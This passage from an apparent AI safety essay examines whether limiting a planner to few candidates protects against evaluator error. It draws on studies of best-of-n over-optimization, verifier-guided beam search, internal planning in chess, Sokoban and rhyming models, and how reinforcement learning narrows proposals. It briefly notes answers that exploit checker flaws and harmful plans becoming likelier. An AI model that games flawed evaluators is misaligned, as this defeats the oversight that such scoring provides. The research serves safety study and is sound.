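In one test, a language model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and Khalaf and colleagues deliberately corrupted the evaluator's highest scores. Even when only the top 5% of summaries had misleading scores, a tuned method beat best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n candidates, by about 10% with roughly 50 or more candidates. A planner drawing three candidates has a 14% chance of including at least one from the top 5%, compared with 92% for a planner drawing 50.

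A second test used normally trained evaluators. A model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and evaluators with 44 million parameters were trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model. Over-optimization was stronger with less training data and with noise in a quarter of the labels. In some runs quality fell as soon as a second candidate was added, so the best number of candidates was 1. In other runs it was flat or falling at first and rose only when there were many candidates.

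The tuned method in these tests was a softened best-of-n, which picks among the n candidates at random, with odds that favor higher scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this softening reduces over-optimization, especially when the evaluator is poor. The quantilizer is similar in that it doesn't always pick the top-scoring candidate.

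### Marking down untypical answers

Shah suggested restricting a planner to plans similar to those its evaluator has experience with. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a similar idea in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a small network on typical answers to predict the evaluator's internal activity. The network predicts less accurately for unfamiliar kinds of answer, so its error measures how atypical an answer is. Their method, called caution, subtracts a penalty proportional to that error from the evaluator's score.

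Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the answers, and the number of candidates, n, ranged from 1 to 512. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Task | Evaluator alone | Evaluator with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
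| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, choosing among 512 answers by the evaluator's score alone almost never selected a correct one. The penalty prevented most of this damage, even though its network had been trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the evaluator and taking the most typical answer worked best.

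This is good evidence for one part of Turner's argument, that an evaluator makes its worst mistakes on strange candidates. But some of the benefit may come from better formatting. In one example, the evaluator ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also ignored the instruction on how to write the final number. Typical answers follow such instructions more often, which helps when the grader needs the final answer in a set format.

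The result also depends on how typicality is measured. With 512 candidates, GSM8K accuracy reached as high as 81% with caution, where the small network learns to predict the evaluator's own activity. It never exceeded 75% when the small network learned to predict the output of a random network instead.

### Search one step at a time

Beam search scores a solution while the model is still writing it, whereas best-of-n scores only complete answers. The model keeps several partial solutions and proposes a few next steps for each. An evaluator (here called a verifier) scores the results, and only the best few go on to the next round. The number kept is the beam width. A good verifier saves computation by discarding mistakes early, but a bad one can misjudge solutions at every step.

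*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with sampling more solutions, using two 7-billion-parameter models. When each method produced a single solution, beam search with a step-by-step verifier outscored sampling by over 20 percentage points on GSM8K problems. With 16 solutions, sampling was ahead, and with 32 it led by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, beam search with a different type of verifier fell behind sampling at four solutions. At 32, it trailed by about 20 points, and beam search with the step-by-step verifier trailed by nearly 30.

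These figures count a problem as solved if any of the solutions is right. Sampling's lead is therefore useful mainly to someone who can pick out the right one with an exact checker, an evaluator with essentially no error on its task. The comparison also shows how much useful work the verifiers discarded. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that Fei Yu and colleagues examined, the verifier had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Search fell further behind when the problems were unfamiliar to the verifier. On the hardest class of MATH problems, search trailed sampling by 24 points at 32 solutions when the verifier had trained on problems of that class and by 33 points when it had not.

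A search can also do worse than making no choice at all. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, ran beam search on five sets of problems with a small math model (1.5 billion parameters) and a larger verifier (7 billion). The search kept five partial solutions and generated five next steps for each. It averaged 46.0% correct, compared with 47.9% for a single unguided answer, and generated 34 times as much text.

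| Task | Single answer | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6% | 77.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6% | 38.5% |
| ScienceQA | 56.0% | 44.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1% | 31.1% |
| Knights & Knaves (logic puzzles) | 44.2% | 38.0% |

The verifier was trained on MATH problems, and both tasks where search helped are mathematical. In a further test on 100 problems per task, widening the search began to hurt performance at a width of about five on OlympiadBench and about three on ScienceQA. A width of three means only nine candidates at each step.

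When Fadeeva and colleagues replaced the verifier with one trained to predict whether a partial solution would end in the right answer, beam search of the same width averaged 58.7%. They got their best result, 63.1%, with a method that combines the two verifiers. It accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on both verifiers' scores, writes several solutions this way, and takes a majority vote on the final answer.

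More elaborate searches run into the same limit. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that tree searches guided by step scores did not beat best-of-n, despite using more computation. The scores became less reliable as the reasoning got deeper, whereas best-of-n needed scores only for complete solutions.

### Are three candidates few enough?

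If a planner's evaluator can distinguish better candidates from worse ones on the task at hand, three candidates are probably well below the turning point, beyond which adding more makes results worse. If it can't, the turning point may be at one candidate, in which case any choice by score does harm.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) showed both cases with the same models and search in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, using beam widths from one to four, with up to 16 candidates at each step. One evaluator was a verifier trained to score reasoning steps. The other was perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own text, with lower scores counted as better.

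With the trained verifier, all three models did best at a width of four, gaining between 3.4 and 8.9 percentage points over a single sample. When perplexity scored the candidates instead, one model gained nothing, while Llama fell from 59.7% to 54.3% and Mistral from 42.4% to 38.5%. In one set of biology questions, the top two candidates had nearly equal perplexity scores in 44% of the choices, so the search often had little basis for choosing between them.

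Dalal and colleagues also derived a formula for how the limit moves with the quality of the evaluator. Suppose one candidate is right and the others are wrong, the right one is truly better by Δ, and the evaluator adds a bell-curve error with standard deviation σ to every score. The luckiest of the wrong candidates gets a bonus of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. This bonus equals the right candidate's advantage when

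$$n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, about 8 if Δ is twice σ, 91 if it is three times σ, and nearly 3,000 if it is four times σ. So a moderately better evaluator allows a much wider search, and a moderately worse one can reduce the limit to the few candidates Turner had in mind.

Dalal and colleagues describe this n as the point beyond which search makes things worse, but their assumptions don't quite support that. Under those assumptions, the right candidate is more likely to get the top score than any single wrong one, however many there are, so taking the top scorer always beats picking a candidate at random. The formula gives the point at which a wrong answer becomes the likely winner. For accuracy to fall below that of a single sample, as it did for Llama and Mistral, the evaluator's errors have to favor wrong answers systematically.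 A planner can have such a bias undetected, and drawing few candidates doesn't remove it.

Still, the n-fold bound limits the effect of the bias when a planner chooses among a few complete candidates, which is why a poor evaluator at small n typically lowers accuracy somewhat but doesn't ruin everything. All of these experiments measure average quality over hundreds or thousands of questions, so none of them could detect a disastrous answer that comes up once in a million draws. The same bound provides the protection against such answers, and it holds on either side of the turning point.

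### Flaws that narrow search hides

Machine translation produced a similar result before the perplexity one. Translation systems commonly ranked translations by the probability their own model assigned to them, and searched with narrow beams. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne wrote an algorithm that finds the most probable translation and ran it on a standard English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words. Researchers had not seen this with beam search because, even with a beam width of 100, it failed to find the most probable translation for most sentences.

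An empty translation can be more probable than any particular good one because each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, and a long sentence has many acceptable translations that share the probability. The empty translation can still be rare, and a system that drew three translations at random would hardly ever draw it.

Turner's protection worked here much as he described. The evaluator had a gross flaw, and narrow search almost never ran into it. But the good translations depended on the search failing to find what the evaluator scored highest. Engineers who judged the evaluator by those translations would have had little reason to expect that a better search would make the translations worse.

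## How many plans do trained networks consider internally?

In the experiments on best-of-n and beam search, engineers set the number of candidates and could read every one. Turner's argument also covers planners that form and compare plans inside a neural network, where nobody sets the number of candidates and they aren't written out. Researchers have found parts of plans in a few such networks. The clearest cases show one or two alternatives competing for a decision, but the experiments could hardly have detected more than that.

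### How researchers find a plan inside a network

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Probing tests what these numbers encode. A researcher records the activations on many inputs and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict something from them, such as the move a chess player will make two turns later. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it.

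Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in some detail, copies a few activations from one run into the other, and lets that run continue. If the output changes a lot, the network was relying on information in those activations. Ablation is a blunter test that sets activations to zero. Steering adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations to push the output in a particular direction.

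### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In the full engine, the policy head proposes moves, the value head evaluates the positions they lead to, and the search budget sets how many positions it evaluates. Leela can provide some evidence about narrow search, but not about human-like proposals, because it learned from games against itself.

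The policy network also plays well with no search at all, reaching a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether it only recognizes patterns or also looks ahead. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version of it does not. Each has a single winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and then a third move by the first player. (They count each player's turn as one move.)

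The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time. In the middle layers, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding the squares directly involved in the first move or the altered detail, no other square had even a third of that effect, measured in log odds. A probe could identify where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

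Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the mechanism. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Other heads move information along the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and seem to help the network work out what a piece could do after it moves. These parts don't cleanly separate into one that proposes lines of play and one that scores them. The study followed only the winning line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares that line with others.

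Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for longer plans and for alternatives. Probes detected traces of the player's own moves up to the seventh, though accuracy fell with distance and was low by then. To test for alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Patching the square of B's third move often made the network more likely to start line A, and the reverse also held. We would expect this if the network weighs the two lines by where they lead.

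There is evidence that the network compares two lines, but the number two reflects the puzzles chosen. A position with five good lines might show evidence of five. The policy head also gives a probability to every legal first move, typically 30 to 40 of them, in a single pass, though nobody has shown that the network looks ahead along each one. Cruz also could not rule out that what looks like planning is sophisticated pattern matching.

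### Forgotten puzzles

A network can find a good plan and then not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports, for each layer, the move that Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped there. In one puzzle, the network's preference changed from queen moves to captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice. The network may have been trying one idea after another, or the early preferences may be unfinished stages of one calculation. The method doesn't show whether the network compared the moves.

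In 8,648 positions, the network ranked the winning move first at some middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues called these forgotten puzzles. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The network still seems to look ahead in these puzzles. Patching gave much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, and probes could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

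The cause appears to be a learned preference for safe play. Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's favored moves affect things like king safety and threats, and found that the late layers increasingly favor caution. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a bolder network wouldn't necessarily play better in normal games. The last layer, where much of the override happens, raises the policy's tournament rating from about 1,670 to 2,268.

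In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. But this comparison requires playing each move and running the value head on the resulting position, which the policy network alone doesn't do. Before any move, the value head gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing, on average. After the correct move, the chance of winning is 75.6%.

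The full engine can do so by searching. At each position in its search, it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where Q is the average evaluation found so far below the move, P is the probability from the policy head, n is the number of visits to this move, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a number that grows slowly. A move with a low P has to wait for its first visit. If all moves look equally good, the rule keeps $P/(1+n)$ roughly equal across them, and the wait is about 1/P visits. A move with a probability of 16%, which is typical of the correct move in a forgotten puzzle, waits for about six visits. A one-in-a-million move waits for about a million, much as it would with independent draws. The real engine departs from this rule of thumb, since moves don't all look equally good and unvisited ones start with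 a lower value.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine with different search budgets, both with its normal policy and with a policy read from the second-to-last layer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the engine played the correct first move.

| Search budget (nodes) | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, earlier layer | Solved puzzles, earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
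| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 76.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 | 98.6 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 | 99.6 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 | 99.9 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.97 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.99 |

With one node, the engine plays the policy's top choice, so the normal policy fails on every forgotten puzzle and succeeds on every solved one. With eight nodes, the engine solves about half of the forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 it solves nearly all of them. The last layer's bias toward cautious moves means the search needs more nodes to find the right move, but it rarely prevents the search from finding it.

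Turner's argument depends on this kind of restraint. A learned distribution keeps the planner from acting on a move that its evaluator would score highly, and the restraint is strong when search is narrow and fades as search widens. But here it blocks good moves. The policy disfavors sacrifices in general, whether or not the evaluator would judge them correctly. It would presumably also block some bad sacrifices that the value head overrates, which is the case that matters for Turner's argument. Sandmann and colleagues selected positions where the blocked move wins, so their figures can't show how often the policy blocks bad sacrifices that the value head overrates.

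Their results also suggest that training can remove the restraint. Leela's policy head learns to match how often the search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training version of the search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of visits went to the correct move. If such positions had come up often enough in training, the policy head would probably have learned to propose the sacrifices. This fits Shah's point that most of the selection can happen before a planner generates its candidates, since each of Leela's proposals draws on many earlier searches that were guided by a value head.

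The same process could teach the policy head the value head's mistakes. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, the training search did not choose the winning move, usually because the value head rated the resulting position as losing. Training on those searches would have taught the policy head to keep avoiding the winning move.

### Finding a route in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network had no built-in planner, but it developed a way of planning that they could largely read from its activations and weights.

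The network stores its plans in what they call path channels, grids of activations laid over the board. A high activation in a "down" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go down. The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It starts short path segments at the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It extends them square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with a preference for going straight.
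3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a segment and can erase it.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by preventing the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next. The network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the path channels for boxes also changed the network's next move in 86.3% of attempts.

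The researchers built a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target to see how the network chooses between them. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections that caused this suppression, both routes stayed active. As in chess, the researchers observed two alternatives because they had designed the test with two.

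The number of candidates the network considers on an ordinary level is harder to determine, because it can extend a segment, run into a wall and erase the last few squares without ever forming a complete plan. The n-fold bound doesn't directly cover a route that emerges from many small competitions between segments. This process is closer to the step-by-step choices whose effects can multiply.

The path channels also serve as the evaluator. The strength of an activation helps determine which direction the network chooses, and Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to a learned estimate of how good each move is. Because the same activations encode both the proposal and its score, this supports Turner's claim that a designer can't replace a planner's generator without changing its evaluator, at least for this network.

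During training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions scored higher, but this evaluator's path activations don't measure the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because it grows all routes at about the same speed and the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. As with the empty translations, the planner's search normally hides a flaw in its scoring.

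The network can also plan further than its training required. It trained on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level once its path-extending connections were made 1.4 times as strong. Its normal planning range therefore depends partly on the strength of a few connections, and more training might change that too.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has no obvious place to store a plan. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether it plans ahead, because the second line has to rhyme with the first. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

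*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found activations representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed these activations, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, so the model had been preparing for the ending. This example shows two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", but the evidence consisted of a few examples from one model, whose weights are not public.

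Three studies in 2026 looked for the same thing in open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. The model must internally represent a future word, and that representation must cause it to write the word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also shape the words that lead up to the future word, which they call backward planning. Both conditions matter because a model can decide on a rhyme early and still write most of the line without regard to it.

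The first tests covered very short plans in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest model usually chose correctly, while the smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the activations for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them often corrected models that had chosen wrongly. The plan in this example is only a word or two long, and only one candidate plan is visible.

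They found less planning in couplets. Near the end of the second line, the larger models retrieve the sound they need from the end of the first. Steering the rhyme at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in these models. The models planned forward, but the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any more likely, so there was little sign that they planned backward.

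Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model toward a different rhyme at the end of the first line, which usually worked about as well as the model's normal rhyming. To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line contained information about its ending. In one example, a steered model replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light".

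These results conflict less than they seem. In most of the 23 models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, the word the next line has to rhyme with. Changing that word's activations changes which rhyme the model has to produce, and the model could respond by attending to that word only when it reaches the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads that usually matter most toward the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen also found hints that larger models prepare short phrases such as "in the night". A model that plans its last few words could do well on Maar and colleagues' test without planning the whole line.

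Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models store a plan at the line break, before they start the second line. They examined 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and did so better in the larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations at every layer with ones from a line that called for a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme in 67% of completions, while no other model did so in more than 7%. The other models continued to rely on the rhyme word itself.

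The patching test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 67% is rough, but the gap is large. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. A probe alone would have suggested that several other models use a stored plan, but patching shows that they hardly use it, if at all.

These studies give little evidence about how many endings a model considers. Steering toward a new rhyme shows that researchers can replace a plan, but the model need not have been considering the replacement beforehand. The researchers also did not identify a part of the model that scores possible endings against each other. "Rabbit" and "habit" may have been competing candidates, like the two routes in Sokoban, or the model may have had one plan and formed another when it lost the first.

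### Candidates these methods could miss

Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela failed to solve, explaining that the network might be looking ahead along some other line but that this would be hard to show without knowing which one. The same problem affects any attempt to count candidate plans. Researchers can test for the winning line, a second line they have chosen, or a particular rhyme. They would probably miss a strange plan that the network briefly considered and rejected, and strange plans matter most for Turner's argument.

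Patching can also miss information that a network spreads over many places. In chess, probes could read the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect. Cruz suggested that the network might use the information indirectly. The network could hold other candidates in the same way, so the one or two alternatives seen so far are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many it considers.

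The plans are also short, and the domains are small. Leela's visible plans cover seven moves, and the rhyme is typically about eight tokens away. Neither is much like a plan for a week of research. Current AI systems also do much of their longer planning in written reasoning, where these counts don't apply.

Larger or differently trained networks may plan more. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, and suggested that ordinary language-model training gives little reason to plan ahead. During that training, a model always continues text that someone else wrote, so a poor choice of "a" or "an" doesn't affect what it has to write next. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own earlier choices, and they expect this may give it more reason to plan.

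## Do a model's proposals stay human-like after reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning may encourage a language model to plan ahead, but it also changes which plans the model proposes. Turner's argument relies on proposals that resemble what people would think of. A language model's proposals resemble these because it was pretrained on human text, but reinforcement learning rewards results whether or not a person would have reached them the same way.

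### What pretraining on human text anchors

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a human-written text, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. After enough text, the model's probabilities roughly match how often people would continue a passage in each way, so someone who asks it for a plan gets something like what a person might have written.

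Proposals can resemble human ones in wording, ideas, or how often harmful plans come up, and one resemblance doesn't guarantee the others. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example of the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This is an odd way to express the ordinary idea that only owners can merge. A model could also describe in perfect English a plan nobody has ever had, or propose a familiar kind of fraud a thousand times as often as people do.

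Turner's argument depends most on how often a model proposes harmful plans. Pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will propose them as often as people do, because people write about many things they would never do. A model that continues a crime novel should propose murders about as often as crime novelists do. Most research on reinforcement learning measures whether models can solve problems with known answers. It shows how training changes the ideas they propose, but provides little evidence about how often they propose harmful ones.

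### Making correct answers more likely

Much of this research concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers against a known solution or tests the model's code. A common version, GRPO, works roughly as follows.

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, often eight.
2. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
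3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training can reinforce a solution only after the model has found it.

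Suppose training made every answer correct while moving the model as little as possible from where it started, as measured by KL divergence. On a problem that the model originally solved with probability s, each correct answer would become 1/s times as likely and the wrong ones would disappear. A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction s of the answers does exactly this. If the model already solved the problem one time in ten, no answer would become more than ten times as likely. (An answer that only exploits a flaw in the checker would get the same boost.)

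Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether real training does more than this. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. If each sample succeeds with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large k indicates whether the model can reach a solution at all. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@256 on that problem is 92%.

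The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on competition math problems. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

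Training more than quadrupled the model's accuracy on the training problems, but when both models had 256 tries at each problem, the trained model solved slightly fewer than the original. On new problems, most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 training steps, while most of the drop in problems solved within 256 tries came later.

Accuracy can rise while pass@256 falls because training can help with some problems at the expense of others. A model that solves each of two problems 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@256 of practically 100%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

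The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as the originals. In repeated attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 math competition, the original Qwen model solved 23, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of about 50 coding problems, another trained model solved 20, all but one of which its original had also solved. A correct number can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems each model solved, and they found at least one sound solution for most of them. They also found that the original model gave the trained model's answers a high probability, but they checked only two problems.

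The models' internals also seem to change little. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) approximates trained models by assuming that their outputs change linearly as their weights move away from the starting values. This approximation is accurate only if the network's internal features stay nearly the same. The KL divergence between the real model and the approximation was at most 0.125 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but about 13 and 18 for two models trained to imitate worked solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that training changes a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

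### Less varied proposals

The ideal training described above would leave the relative odds of the correct answers unchanged, but real training tends to favor correct answers that are already common. The model samples them more often, so training reinforces them more often, which makes them even more common.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed this over 20 passes through a set of math problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training went to problems on which the model got at least seven of its eight answers right.

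Their explanation starts with how quickly pass@256 saturates. Raising a problem's success rate p by a small amount raises its pass@k by about $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that amount. If the model gets one of eight answers right, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers more alike.

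Keeping the model close to its starting point doesn't necessarily preserve variety. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty, accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower than without it. Sampling more randomly from the trained model recovered only part of the lost coverage.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that some trained models became less certain about each token on average, so their wording could vary more, but their final answers varied less. They also trained one model in two ways on the same set of problems. On a science and math test, the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 40.8% with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the version trained on worked solutions. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement learning version scored lower, at 55.1% compared with 66.9%.

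When a planner's three candidates are nearly identical, its evaluator has less influence on what the planner does. This limits the damage from evaluator error, but it makes the planner more dependent on whatever training taught it to propose, which was Shah's concern.

### Solutions the original model didn't find

Mingjie Liu and colleagues challenged the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has. Their recipe, ProRL (2025), trains the model for unusually long and adds several measures to keep it exploring, including periodically resetting the reference model that a KL penalty keeps it close to. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Liu and colleagues reported new abilities on tasks where the original model did poorly, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters.

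Wu and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote ProRL, compared the released ProRL models with their starting model on 3,404 questions, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may not solve it in the next few thousand. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

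The results varied by task. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time with a single attempt and the starting model was right 12% of the time, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. The starting model had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't start from a model trained only on human text.

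Sun and colleagues produced a much clearer gain. They invented a programming language for building small factories that sort robots by colored tape, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs in it. In one family of puzzles, the original model solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem, so rewarding only complete solutions didn't help. They therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the problems for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

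These solutions were new to the model but may still resemble human ones, since people designed the puzzles and chose the partial credit that led the model to them. The trained models in the study did well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills, but they mostly failed when a problem required an unconventional approach.

Making familiar steps more reliable can produce a solution that the original model would almost never write. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving simple skills the model already has. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It completes the whole solution about once in 1,000 tries. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, it completes the solution 60% of the time. Making each step less than twice as likely has made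 the whole solution about 600 times as likely. A harmful plan made of ordinary steps could become more likely in the same way.

The choice of training problems also matters. Nguyen and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on easy problems, hard problems or both. On a test of olympiad problems, the original model's pass@128 was 68.8%. It rose to 69.9% after training on hard problems, but fell to 66.4% after training on easy ones and to 67.9% after training on both. When they continued training on hard problems, overall pass@128 declined because the model forgot easier ones, but pass@128 kept rising on problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. Some of that rise is luck, since the original model might have solved a few of these problems with fresh attempts, but training on all the problems didn't produce the same steady gain.

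Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the original model never solved, but made a larger number unsolvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, and gave wrong answers a negative reward, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

These findings are largely compatible. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to new solutions when the problems are hard for it and its failed attempts provide some useful signal. Training on problems the model already solves mostly makes its usual answers more reliable and its rare ones rarer. A total pass@k score combines these gains and losses, so it can fall even while the model learns new solutions.

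A better test would follow individual problems through training and draw fresh samples from the original model to measure the role of luck. It would also need larger models, since most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the coding model's average and best-of-K scores both rose throughout training. Sullivan and Koller credit scaled-up reinforcement learning with most of the recent progress that has let AI solve long-standing mathematical problems. Those solutions include ideas that people had not found, whether or not the pretrained models could have reached them with enough attempts.

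### Move 37 and the removal of human games

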